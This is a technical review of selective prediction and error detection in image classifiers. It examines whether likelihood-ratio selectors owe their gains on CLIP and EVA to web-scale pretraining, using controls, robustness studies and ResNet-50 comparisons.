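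Temperature strongly affects the calibration of models like CLIP. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models that match images with text. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on ImageNet and shifted versions of it. With default temperatures, these models weren't necessarily better calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. After temperature tuning, their average calibration error was 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the ImageNet classifiers.

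Tuning the temperature needed only 40 to 50 labelled images. The temperature that minimises calibration error may not be the best one for abstaining, but tuning takes so little labelled data that beating untuned MSP on CLIP is weak evidence for a new selector.

### What each control holds fixed

Researchers have several ways to fill in the small-model row of the table or replace it with something more informative. All of them keep the rules and test images the same, but they change different amounts of the backbone.

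| Control | Also stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load a public ImageNet-1K-only checkpoint | usually nothing | training data, and usually architecture, size, objective and supervision |
| Train the large model's architecture from scratch on ImageNet-1K | architecture and size | training data, and often objective and supervision |
| Keep a CLIP ResNet-50 and change its training corpus | architecture, size and objective | source of the data, and often the amount |
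| Test many backbones and analyse the variance | nothing | everything, with statistics to separate the causes |

For a ResNet-50 control, researchers often load a public checkpoint. Heng and Soh, for example, took theirs from the official PyTorch repository. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it's a different experiment from retraining the large model on less data.

The CLIP model has a ViT-H/14 image encoder, a transformer with roughly 630 million parameters. The ResNet-50 has about 25 million and learned from class labels instead of captions. Switching between them therefore changes the data, architecture, size, objective and supervision together. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) similarly points out that CLIP differs from typical classifiers in its loss function, training data and use of captions as labels, which makes it hard to say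 which difference explains its robustness.

If a gain persists after all these changes, web-scale pretraining isn't necessary for it. Pretraining could still affect the size of the gain, since the effects of several changes could have cancelled out.

If a gain on CLIP disappears on a smaller network trained on ImageNet labels, there are several possible explanations. The smaller network's features may contain less information. Training on labels may have removed distinctions that captions preserve. A selector that learns from the classifier's mistakes on ImageNet's training images may have fewer mistakes to learn from when the classifier trained on those same images. Only some of these explanations involve the scale of the pretraining data, and none of them changes the finding that the new rule beat the old one on CLIP.

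Training the large architecture from scratch on ImageNet-1K rules out architecture and size as explanations, but big transformers are hard to train on so few images. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) tried this with ViT-L/14 in *Interpreting CLIP* and couldn't get it to converge. A badly trained large model would be a poor control, because a gain could disappear on it for reasons unrelated to web data.

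### Analysing the variance across many backbones

With many backbones and rules, researchers can fit a model of the form

score = overall average + effect of the backbone + effect of the rule + interaction + noise

and calculate how much each term contributes to the variation in the scores. The invented table is small enough to do by hand. The overall average is 13.5. The backbone averages, 19 and 8, lie 5.5 points on either side of it, and the rule averages, 15 and 12, lie 1.5 points on either side. Adding these effects predicts each cell to within 0.5 points, and that remainder is the interaction. Squaring the deviations and summing over the four cells gives 121 for the backbone, 9 for the rule and 1 for the interaction.

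The backbone therefore accounts for 92% of the variation, the rule for 7% and the interaction for less than 1%. Yet the new rule cuts AURC by 40% on the large model, and its gain there is twice its gain on the small one. A rule that accounts for little of the variation can still matter a lot to someone who has already chosen a backbone. The shares also depend on which backbones the researchers include, and a sample of very different networks makes any rule look unimportant.

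With one measurement per cell, researchers can't distinguish the interaction from noise, so they need repeated training runs or resampled test images. Public models also aren't a random sample. Newer ones tend to be larger, to be transformers and to have seen more data, and when these properties always occur together, no statistical method can separate their effects.

### Matching accuracy to study robustness

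The best-controlled experiments on pretraining data measure how accurate a classifier remains when images change in appearance, which is a simpler question than selective prediction or OOD detection. In 2021, OpenAI researchers compared their new CLIP models with existing models that were equally accurate on ImageNet. The best CLIP model matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels, and was far more accurate on sketches, artistic renditions and other natural shifts. Across seven such shifts, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted images.

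OpenAI's researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to the same CLIP features, using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly. Only the classifier had changed, so a controlled comparison has to hold it fixed as well as the features.

Researchers call the advantage at matched accuracy "effective robustness". They first fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, using ordinary ImageNet models. In the version that Crabbé and colleagues use, a model with ImageNet accuracy a has an expected shifted accuracy e given by

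ln(e / (1 − e)) = 0.76 ln(a / (1 − a)) − 1.49

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected from its performance on the original test set. For example, if a model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet is expected to get about 30% on the shifted images but gets 40%, its effective robustness is about 10 points.

Comparing models matched on accuracy didn't explain where CLIP's advantage came from. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes: the number of training images, their source, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss that pulls matching images and captions together.

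ImageNet-Captions, a dataset built to test the effect of captions, pairs 463,622 of ImageNet's training images with their original Flickr text. A CLIP ResNet-50 trained on these images and captions fell roughly on the line for ordinary ImageNet models, as did the same image encoder trained on the same images with ordinary labels, so the captions added no effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but didn't lift the model above the line either.

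They also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. They started with an image encoder trained without text on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million Flickr images. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of those images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model with the same architecture and the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

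Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the number of images is an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Their evidence is good, partly because the two main experiments test this from opposite directions.

### One ResNet-50, different training data

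Crabbé and colleagues report accuracies for CLIP ResNet-50 models trained on several datasets and for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. The shifted accuracy is an average over five test sets, and the last column comes from applying the formula above to the rounded figures.

| Training data | Images | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's web collection | 400 million | 60% | 44% | 21 points |
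| CC-12M, web images with captions | 12 million | 36% | 27% | 14 points |
| YFCC-15M, Flickr images with captions | 15 million | 32% | 18% | 7 points |
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.46 million | 28% | 10% | 0 points |
| ImageNet-1K with labels | 1.28 million | 70% | 30% | 0 points |

The comparison between CC-12M and YFCC-15M comes closest to isolating the effect of the data source. The architecture and type of training are the same and the collections are similar in size, yet the model trained on CC-12M has about twice the effective robustness with fewer images. The comparison with labelled ImageNet is less clean because CLIP uses a slightly modified ResNet-50. The labelled model's 70% is also well below the 77% that Fang and colleagues cite for a standard ResNet-50, which suggests that retraining the network introduced differences in the training recipe.

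Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes much of the robustness advantage of web pretraining. It raises the OpenAI model's ImageNet accuracy from 60% to 76% but leaves its accuracy on shifted data almost unchanged at 43%, so its effective robustness drops from about 21 points to 8. Researchers who control for the backbone therefore need to count a web-pretrained model and its fine-tuned version as different backbones.

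Web collections also differ in which shifts they help with. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP ResNet-50 models on six collections, usually with no more than 15 million images from each. No collection was best on every shift. Images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while images from Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.

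Pretraining on a mixture of 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, another web collection, gave effective robustness between the levels for each collection alone. Doubling the mixture to 30 million images didn't change that. So it makes little sense to treat "web-scale pretraining" as a single cause whose strength depends only on the number of images.

All of these robustness results use ImageNet as the reference. Crabbé and colleagues point out that when Shi and others (2023) matched models on YFCC-15M instead, no model, including CLIP, was clearly more robust than the rest. A model trained on ImageNet has an advantage when tested on ImageNet, so a web-trained model with the same ImageNet score is probably better in general. Matching on a different test set can remove that advantage, and comparisons of selectors at matched accuracy have the same weakness.

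### From robustness to detection and calibration

The source of the training data can also affect OOD detection. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 84 CLIP models without fine-tuning, alongside 127 ImageNet models. They plotted detection performance against ImageNet accuracy and looked for groups of models that departed from the general trend. At the same accuracy, CLIP models trained on OpenAI's collection detected unknown classes better than those trained on LAION in three of the test scenarios, and the source of the images mattered more than how many there were.

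Calibration also varied with the training data. Earlier work had found CLIP models unusually well calibrated, but had mainly tested models trained on OpenAI's dataset. Tu and colleagues found that models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on different subsets of LAION could differ in calibration even when their accuracy was similar.

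These models have many architectures, so the evidence is less tightly controlled than the ResNet-50 comparisons. Comparing CLIP with ImageNet models also changes the scoring rule slightly along with the backbone, because Tu and colleagues scored CLIP by how well an image matches the class names and the ImageNet models by ordinary MSP. Comparisons between CLIP models avoid this problem.

More importantly, these results are all backbone effects. They show that the training data changes how well a rule works, but not whether it changes a new rule's advantage over an old one. Researchers could test this by running both rules on the CLIP ResNet-50 models trained on OpenAI's collection, on CC-12M and on YFCC-15M. All three models are public, so this would require no training. If the new rule's advantage were about the same on each, the choice of web data would be an unlikely explanation for it.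 If the advantage appeared only on the OpenAI model, the data would be a much more likely explanation, although that model also saw far more images and is far more accurate.

### Rules that need text

Researchers can't use the usual ResNet-50 control for some detectors, because those detectors can't run on a classifier trained only on ImageNet. For example, a detector that compares an image with the written names of possible unknown classes needs a text encoder. An ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't have one and outputs only 1,000 class scores.

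MSP and RLog can be computed on a ResNet-50 because it produces its own logits. The comparison with CLIP isn't exact, though, because CLIP's logits depend on how the researcher words the class descriptions, which a ResNet-50 doesn't use. Heng and Soh found that describing each class as a clear, high-quality photo slightly improved their results on CLIP.

The closest way to test a text-based detector without pretraining on a large web collection would be to use a CLIP model trained only on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues trained one on the full dataset, using captions made from the class names, and it reached 76.6% accuracy. But its text encoder was trained only on those 1,000 names in fixed phrases, so it would represent the name of an unknown class poorly. Models trained on ImageNet-Captions learn from more varied text, but their accuracies of 25% to 28% are too low for a fair test. Researchers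 can compare text-based detectors across CLIP models trained on different web collections, which would show how much a gain depends on the choice of web data, but not whether it would exist without web pretraining.

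## A direct test: likelihood-ratio selectors on CLIP, EVA and ResNet-50

Heng and Soh's selectors need only a classifier's features, its logits and a labelled training set, so they can run on an ordinary ResNet-50 as well as on CLIP. In their ICLR 2026 paper, they concluded from their ResNet-50 results that large-scale pretraining hadn't produced the gains they found on CLIP and EVA. On the ResNet-50, their best selector still beat every older one on average, but by much less than on CLIP, and two of their four new selectors did worse than MSP.

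### The ideal score

Let p_c(x) be the probability density of an image x among the images a classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among the images the classifier gets wrong. A selector can fail by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a lemma about choices of this kind. Applied to selectors, it says that among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, the one that accepts the fewest wrong answers accepts x whenever

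p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ γ

for some threshold γ. Any score that increases with this likelihood ratio gives the same ranking, so it is equally good.

The ratio also gives the lowest risk at every level of coverage. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, then by Bayes' rule

P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [a / (1 − a)] × [p_c(x) / p_w(x)]

Since a is the same for every image, ranking images by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images, and the images come in three kinds.

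| Kind of image | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Ratio | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 10% | 6 | 96% |
| Cluttered | 30% | 30% | 1 | 80% |
| Dark | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 40% |

A selector that accepts only the clear images has 50% coverage and 4% risk. If it also accepts the cluttered ones, coverage rises to 80% and risk to 10%.

This is the same ideal as in Chow's result from 1970. The ratio is useful because it suggests a new way to approximate that ideal: collect examples of right and wrong answers, and estimate a density for each group. (An earlier method, *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, uses a different ratio. It compares the real data distribution with an idealised one on which the model would perform well.)

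The theory treats shifted images like any others, so a sketch that the classifier gets right counts towards p_c. But in practice Heng and Soh estimate both densities from ImageNet's training photographs, which may be a poor guide to how correctly and incorrectly classified sketches are distributed, and their theorems don't cover the error this could introduce.

### When MSP and RLog are optimal

Heng and Soh first show that two existing scores can match the ideal ranking. MSP does so if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its largest softmax probability, d₁, equals the chance that its answer is right. The odds of a right answer are then d₁ / (1 − d₁), which increase with d₁.

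RLog needs a further assumption. Let d₂ be the second-largest probability and L the total probability of all the remaining classes. Then

RLog = ln(d₁ / d₂) = ln(d₁ / (1 − d₁)) + ln(1 + L / d₂)

The first term is the logarithm of the odds, so RLog is close to optimal if the second term is negligible, which requires L to be much smaller than d₂. When L is larger, RLog can be misleading. For example, a calibrated classifier is equally likely to be right about two images with d₁ = 0.6, but their RLog scores can differ. RLog is 0.43 if the second class has a probability of 0.39, and 1.79 if the second class has 0.10 and the other classes share 0.30.

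Heng and Soh support the assumption by citing the high top-5 accuracy of modern classifiers. This is weak support, because high top-5 accuracy means only that the right class is usually among the five ranked highest. The third, fourth and fifth classes could still have substantial probability compared with the second.

If a classifier were perfectly calibrated, RLog could at best tie with MSP, so its advantage in practice must come from miscalibration. Rescaling the logits doesn't change RLog, which protects it from one common kind of miscalibration. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it either. *One Score, Two Decisions (2026)*, which applies the same subtraction to the diagnosis of rare diseases, cautions that such invariance doesn't guarantee a useful confidence score, so the score's usefulness has to be measured.

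### Estimating the ratio from right and wrong examples

The two new distance scores, Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN, don't depend on calibrated probabilities. Both start by running the classifier on the labelled training images and separating the features of the images it gets right from those of the images it gets wrong.

Δ-MDS is based on the Mahalanobis distance score, or MDS, and works as follows:

1. For each class i, average the features of its correctly classified images to get a centre μᵢᶜ. Average the features of its misclassified images to get a second centre μᵢʷ.
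2. Compute one covariance matrix Sᶜ for all the correctly classified images and another, Sʷ, for all the misclassified ones.
3. For a new image with features φ, find D_c, the largest value over all classes of −(φ − μᵢᶜ)ᵀ (Sᶜ)⁻¹ (φ − μᵢᶜ). Find D_w in the same way from the misclassified images.
4. Use D_c − D_w as the score.

The score is high when the image lies closer to a centre of correctly classified images than to any centre of misclassified ones. Misclassified images are grouped by their true class, so an image of a dog that the classifier labelled a cat goes into the dog group.

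The theorem for Δ-MDS assumes that the features of correctly classified images follow one Gaussian distribution and those of misclassified images another. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant. Subtracting the two logarithms gives

D_c − D_w = 2 ln(p_c / p_w) + constant

so the score ranks images exactly as the likelihood ratio does. But the proof compares one Gaussian with one other, whereas the algorithm has a thousand centres on each side. A density with a thousand centres is a sum of a thousand Gaussians, and using only the nearest one is an approximation. The theorem is therefore a good motivation for the method, but it doesn't prove that the method as implemented is optimal, even if every class is Gaussian.

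Δ-KNN avoids the Gaussian assumption and ignores classes. It measures u, the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest correctly classified training image, and v, the distance to its k-th nearest misclassified one. The score is ln v − ln u.

This formula comes from a simple way of estimating density. Suppose the features have d dimensions and there are N_c correctly classified training images. A ball of radius u around the new image contains k of them, and its volume is proportional to uᵈ, so the density is roughly proportional to k / (N_c uᵈ). With N_w misclassified images, the same reasoning gives k / (N_w vᵈ). Therefore

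ln(p_c / p_w) ≈ d (ln v − ln u) + ln(N_w / N_c)

The dimension and the two counts are the same for every new image, so they don't affect the ranking.

For example, an image at a distance of 0.5 from the correctly classified images and 0.8 from the misclassified ones scores ln(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. An image six times as far from both, at 3.0 and 4.8, gets the same score, although plain k-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) would give it much lower confidence. Δ-KNN doesn't penalise an image just for being unfamiliar, which seems desirable when a known class appears in a new style.

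The theorem for Δ-KNN assumes that both densities are continuous and bounded away from zero. It also requires k to grow without limit as the training data does, while shrinking towards zero as a fraction of both groups of training images. Heng and Soh use k = 25 with features that have a thousand or more dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours can be far away. They acknowledge that real datasets may not meet the theorem's conditions.

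The paper also replaces the distance to the k-th neighbour with the average log distance to the nearest k. With enough data this only adds a constant, so the theory still applies. On CLIP, the change lowered the average NAURC over seven test sets from 0.233 to 0.225.

### Adding RLog

To use both the training images and the classifier's own decision boundaries, Heng and Soh add a distance score to a logit score:

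combined score = Δ-MDS or Δ-KNN + λ × RLog

The weight λ also compensates for the scores' different scales. For Δ-MDS, it is 10,000 on CLIP and 1,000 on EVA. For Δ-KNN, it is 10 on CLIP and 0.5 on EVA.

The supporting lemma treats each score as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with its own estimates of the two densities. The weighted sum of the two scores is then the logarithm of the first ratio times the second ratio raised to the power λ. This sum is optimal if the product ranks images in the same order as the true ratio, but the lemma gives no reason to expect that it will. If both scores were optimal for the same images, they would rank them identically, and adding them would not improve the ranking. An improvement over both scores therefore means that neither was optimal.

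### Results on the three backbones

The CLIP model learned from web images selected by a data-filtering network, and EVA is the "giant" version.

The main comparison uses the ImageNet-1K validation set and three shifted test sets, all of which cover the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs collected in a similar way, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-C contains photographs with added blur, noise, weather effects or digital distortions, here at the highest severity. The comparison mixes each shifted set with the validation images, as Liang and colleagues did, so the four results overlap. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images and the validation set has 50,000, so five sixths of the ImageNet-V2 mixture is ordinary ImageNet.

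The table gives the average NAURC over the four sets, with the percentage gains worked out from those averages.

| Selector | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 |
| RLog | 0.239 | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| Δ-MDS + RLog | 0.193 | 0.157 | 0.195 |
| Δ-KNN + RLog | 0.187 | 0.166 | 0.202 |
| Best combination's gain over MSP | 61% | 41% | 14% |
| Best combination's gain over RLog | 22% | 9% | 6% |

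On average, both combinations beat both older scores on all three backbones. Using Δ-MDS with RLog on every backbone improves on RLog by 19%, 9% and 6%, so the gain doesn't depend on picking the better combination for each one.

Switching from MSP to RLog, which Liang and colleagues had already proposed for this purpose, accounts for 82% of the total improvement over MSP on CLIP, 86% on EVA and 61% on the ResNet-50. The gain over RLog is therefore a better measure of what the new distance scores contribute.

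The best combination helps CLIP most, lowering NAURC by 0.052, compared with 0.015 on EVA and 0.012 on the ResNet-50. EVA also depends on web-scale pretraining, since it learned to predict CLIP's features, yet its gain is close to the ResNet-50's. On the ordinary ImageNet images, the ResNet-50's gain is twice EVA's (0.012 against 0.006). EVA's gain is larger on the mixtures with sketches (0.025 against 0.010) and distorted photographs (0.020 against 0.013). If pretraining increases the gain from the method, it doesn't do so consistently.

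Heng and Soh expected Δ-MDS to suit classifiers trained on labels, because training a softmax classifier is closely related to fitting a Gaussian to each class. The ResNet-50 results fit that explanation, since Δ-MDS gives the better combination there, as it does on EVA. On CLIP, Δ-KNN gives the better combination.

### Why the gains are so large on CLIP

Part of the 61% gain over MSP may come from a scaling problem. CLIP normally multiplies the similarities between an image and the class names by a learned constant, typically about 100, before applying the softmax. Heng and Soh describe their logits as the similarities themselves, and their results look as if they left the constant out.

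Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.35 to its best class, 0.25 to the next and 0.15 to each of the other 998. A second image has similarities of 0.36, 0.355 and 0.15. The second image's top two classes are nearly tied, so its confidence score should be lower. With a multiplier of 100, MSP is above 0.999 for the first image and about 0.62 for the second. Without the multiplier, every class has a probability of roughly one in a thousand, and MSP is slightly higher for the second image (0.00123 against 0.00122).

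Without the multiplier, MSP would mostly follow the top similarity, as MaxLogit does. MSP and MaxLogit have the same NAURC, 0.542, on ordinary ImageNet images. Without it, Energy would mostly follow the average similarity to all thousand classes, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Energy's average NAURC on CLIP is 1.09, worse than random. With the usual multiplier, Energy should have been close to MaxLogit, which averages 0.502. The multiplier doesn't affect RLog, so the 22% gain over RLog doesn't have this problem.

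Another weakness of the comparison with RLog on CLIP is that Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN use the labels of ImageNet's training images, which neither CLIP nor RLog had used. EVA and the ResNet-50 had already trained on those labels. To isolate the value of the likelihood ratio on CLIP, researchers could give the same labelled images to a simple baseline, such as a small network trained to predict whether CLIP is right.

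Gains can also vary with the quality of the baseline score, even when the architecture stays the same. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested a related selector, CANARY, which combines MSP with the distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class, after removing the directions in which features vary most. Across nine ImageNet backbones, CANARY helped more when MSP was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On two fine-tuned versions of the same ViT-B/16, it raised AUROC by 0.42 points on the version where MSP was weaker and by 0.08 points on the other.

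In the table, the gain over MSP is largest on CLIP, where MSP was worst, and smallest on the ResNet-50, where MSP was best. So the gain on the ResNet-50 may be smaller partly because MSP had less room for improvement, and not necessarily because the method needs web-trained features. The gains over RLog fit this explanation less well, because RLog is worse on the ResNet-50 than on EVA, yet the gain is slightly smaller on the ResNet-50.

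### The distance scores without RLog

Separating correctly classified examples from misclassified ones greatly improves the distance scores on every backbone. The table again gives the average NAURC over the four test sets.

| Selector | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | 0.619 | 0.284 | 0.977 |
| Δ-MDS | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.380 |
| KNN | 0.567 | 0.282 | 0.940 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.235 | 0.188 | 0.521 |
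| MSP, for comparison | 0.479 | 0.264 | 0.226 |

On the ResNet-50, ordinary MDS is barely better than random on average (0.977) and worse than random on the mixtures with sketches (1.19) and distorted photographs (1.23). Δ-MDS reduces the average to 0.380 and the other two figures to 0.390 and 0.338. The average improvement is proportionally slightly larger than on CLIP, so Δ-MDS doesn't need web-scale pretraining to work.

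Even so, both improved scores do worse than MSP on all four test sets with the ResNet-50, although they beat it on average with CLIP and EVA. Switching from the ResNet-50 to EVA lowers the NAURC of Δ-MDS from 0.380 to 0.180 but raises that of MSP from 0.226 to 0.264. Which of these two scores looks better therefore depends on the model tested.

The distance scores work less well on the ResNet-50 than on EVA, probably more because of the models' features than because of overlap in training data. On EVA, even ordinary MDS and KNN are nearly as good as MSP. The overlap may still contribute, since the ResNet-50 had trained on the images used to fit the scores and so may have made few typical mistakes to learn from. But EVA had trained on ImageNet too, and the scores work well there.

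The large improvement in the distance scores adds little to RLog, and this may be because the logits already contain much of what Δ-MDS gains from right and wrong examples. Shin and Kim found a similar pattern when they compared distance to the predicted class with distance to the whole training set. On a ViT-B/16, using the predicted class improved AUROC by 5.6 points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points once they added MSP, because MSP already contained most of the same information.

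Combining scores can also make error detection worse. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a small network, ResNet-18, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested several scores for detecting its mistakes. MSP had an AUROC of 0.923, and the distance to the centre of the predicted class had 0.822. A logistic regression on MSP and entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) reached 0.924, but adding the distance reduced this to 0.881, even though the regression fitted a weight for each score. However, the experiment had a single training run, and the distance was much simpler than Δ-MDS and used only correctly classified examples.

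### A better selector or a better backbone

Someone choosing a complete system also cares about how many mistakes the classifier makes, so the next table gives the average AURC in hundredths.

| Backbone | MSP | Best combination | Method gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 15.8 | 0.7 |
| CLIP | 11.5 | 6.43 | 5.1 |
| EVA | 5.43 | 3.86 | 1.6 |

Replacing the ResNet-50 with EVA while keeping MSP cuts AURC by 67%, from 16.5 to 5.43. Replacing MSP with the best new selector while keeping the ResNet-50 cuts it by 4%. Changing the backbone therefore reduces AURC about sixteen times as much as changing the selector. CLIP with the best selector has an AURC of 6.43, which is worse than EVA's with MSP.

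EVA's advantage with MSP comes entirely from accuracy. MSP has a slightly lower NAURC on the ResNet-50 than on EVA on three of the four test sets, and a much lower one on the mixture with sketches (0.196 against 0.319). EVA is no better at ranking its own mistakes by MSP, but it makes far fewer of them. Together, the AURC and NAURC figures imply that EVA gets about 11% of the ordinary ImageNet images wrong and the ResNet-50 about 27%. (A standard ResNet-50 gets about 23% wrong, so the checkpoint or the image preparation may have been unusual.)

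The selector still matters to someone who already has a good backbone. On EVA, the best combination cuts AURC by another 29%.

### How strong the ResNet-50 evidence is

A selector that combines RLog with distances to right and wrong examples can beat RLog on a ResNet-50 with no web-scale pretraining, so such pretraining isn't necessary for a gain. This supports part of Heng and Soh's claim that the ResNet-50 results "affirm that the gains stem from algorithmic improvements" and not from large-scale pretraining. But most of the gain seen on CLIP disappears on the ResNet-50, so pretraining may still contribute to it. The comparison can't establish that pretraining caused the difference, because the backbones also differ in architecture, size and supervision.

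Their claim that their methods beat all the baselines on the ResNet-50 is too broad. The two distance scores do worse than MSP, and so do both combinations on the mixture with sketches, where MSP has an NAURC of 0.196, compared with 0.215 for Δ-MDS with RLog and 0.221 for Δ-KNN with RLog.

RLog is probably the weak point, since it scores 0.225 on that mixture without the distance scores. The ResNet-50 gets about half of these images wrong, and on many sketches it probably spreads its probability over many classes, which would violate the assumption that only the top two classes matter. Adding Δ-MDS to MSP might have worked better, but the ResNet-50 results include only combinations with RLog.

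The average gain over RLog on the ResNet-50 is also small, at 0.012 for Δ-MDS and 0.005 for Δ-KNN. The Δ-MDS gain is just above the 0.01 that Cattelan and Silva treat as negligible in their averages. Δ-MDS improves on RLog by 0.010 to 0.013 on each of the four test sets, which makes a fluke less likely, although the sets share many images. The table has no error bars. Each test has at least 50,000 images, so the choice of images probably adds little noise, but the results come from one public checkpoint, so we can't tell how much the gain would vary with a different ResNet-50.

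The choice of λ could also matter. As λ grows, the combined ranking approaches that of RLog alone, so someone who chose λ by its results on the test images could always do about as well as RLog, and would probably find a small gain by chance. Heng and Soh list their values of λ for CLIP and EVA, but not for the ResNet-50. On CLIP, the results for Δ-KNN with RLog weren't very sensitive to λ. The same check would be more valuable on the ResNet-50, where the gain is much smaller.

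The SIRC baseline, an older selector that combines a softmax score with a measure of the features, may also have needed better settings. Its average NAURC on the ResNet-50 is 0.718, more than three times MSP's, even though it starts from the same softmax information. Beating SIRC here is therefore weak evidence of a better selector, but this doesn't affect the comparison with RLog.

### Unknown classes and text

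Heng and Soh also tested unknown classes, but only on CLIP and EVA, using four mixtures of ImageNet with other image collections. On CLIP, the average NAURC was 0.336 for MSP, 0.245 for RLog and 0.182 for Δ-KNN with RLog. On EVA, the average AURC was 8.20 for MSP, 6.80 for RLog, 5.70 for Δ-MDS alone and 5.75 for Δ-MDS with RLog, so essentially the whole gain came from the distance score.

A ResNet-50 run with unknown classes would be especially informative. On EVA, the distance scores accounted for nearly all of the method's ability to handle unknown classes, but on known classes they deteriorated more than any other part of the method without a large pretrained backbone. We can't tell from the gains on known classes whether the distance scores would still handle unknown classes on ResNet-50.

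The gains on text were small. Heng and Soh fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews and tested it on ordinary and shifted reviews. The best selector combined Δ-MDS with MSP. Compared with MSP alone, it lowered NAURC by about 4%, from 0.368 to 0.354 on the ordinary reviews and from 0.401 to 0.387 on the shifted ones. RLog was slightly worse than MSP, and adding Δ-MDS only brought it level with MSP. Separating right from wrong examples again improved the distance scores far more than the best result. On the shifted reviews, it reduced the NAURC of MDS from 0.750 to 0.422 and that of KNN from 0.711 to 0.412, but both still did worse than MSP.

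## What surveys of many pretrained classifiers show about selective prediction

In Heng and Soh's experiments, EVA was trained on far more data than the ResNet-50, but MSP ranked its mistakes no better. In surveys of public ImageNet classifiers, pretraining on more data also seems to do little to improve this ranking, although it usually reduces the number of mistakes. The training recipe matters more, and some recipes seem to make the ranking so much worse that a new selector can look impressive just by correcting the problem.

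### One selector on 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, ran MSP on 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public repositories. They used the same selector throughout, so every difference in the results comes from the backbone.

Their main measure of ranking is AUROC, here the probability that a classifier gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A classifier can't raise its AUROC just by making fewer mistakes. AUROC ranged from 77% to 88%, with a median of 85%. They also measured how many images a classifier can answer while meeting a required accuracy.

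The best classifier, a large Vision Transformer called ViT-L/16-384, could classify 47% of the images with 99% accuracy. The worst by AUROC was EfficientNet-V2-XL, which couldn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, despite its ImageNet-21K pretraining. ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the better AURC of the two because it was more accurate overall.

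Across all 523 classifiers, there was almost no rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC (0.03). Within families of similar networks, the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others.

| Family | Classifiers | Correlation of AUROC with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 9 | 1.00 |
| ViT, most successful recipes | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, with distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
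| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

The two XCiT rows use the same type of transformer, but distillation, which trains a network to copy another network's probabilities, reversed the relationship between accuracy and the ability to rank mistakes. Someone who surveyed only one of these families could have concluded that more accurate classifiers are better at ranking their mistakes, or worse, depending on the family.

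### More data or a different recipe

Galil and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that had the same architecture and differed, as far as possible, in only one part of their training. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K slightly improved calibration but tended to lower AUROC. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and by more than any other kind of training they compared. It helped even when the teacher network was poor at ranking its own mistakes.

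One method combined ImageNet-21K pretraining with distillation and did very well, but the benefit probably came from distillation. Classing the method simply as pretraining would attribute that benefit to the extra data.

In a separate comparison of eight pairs of ViTs, pretraining raised AUROC by only 0.16 points, but the pairs weren't as well matched as Galil and colleagues describe. According to their list of training settings, the pretrained models used label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%. The others instead used mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. The loss functions differed too. Any of these differences could affect the ranking, so they could have hidden a benefit from the extra data or produced the small gain.

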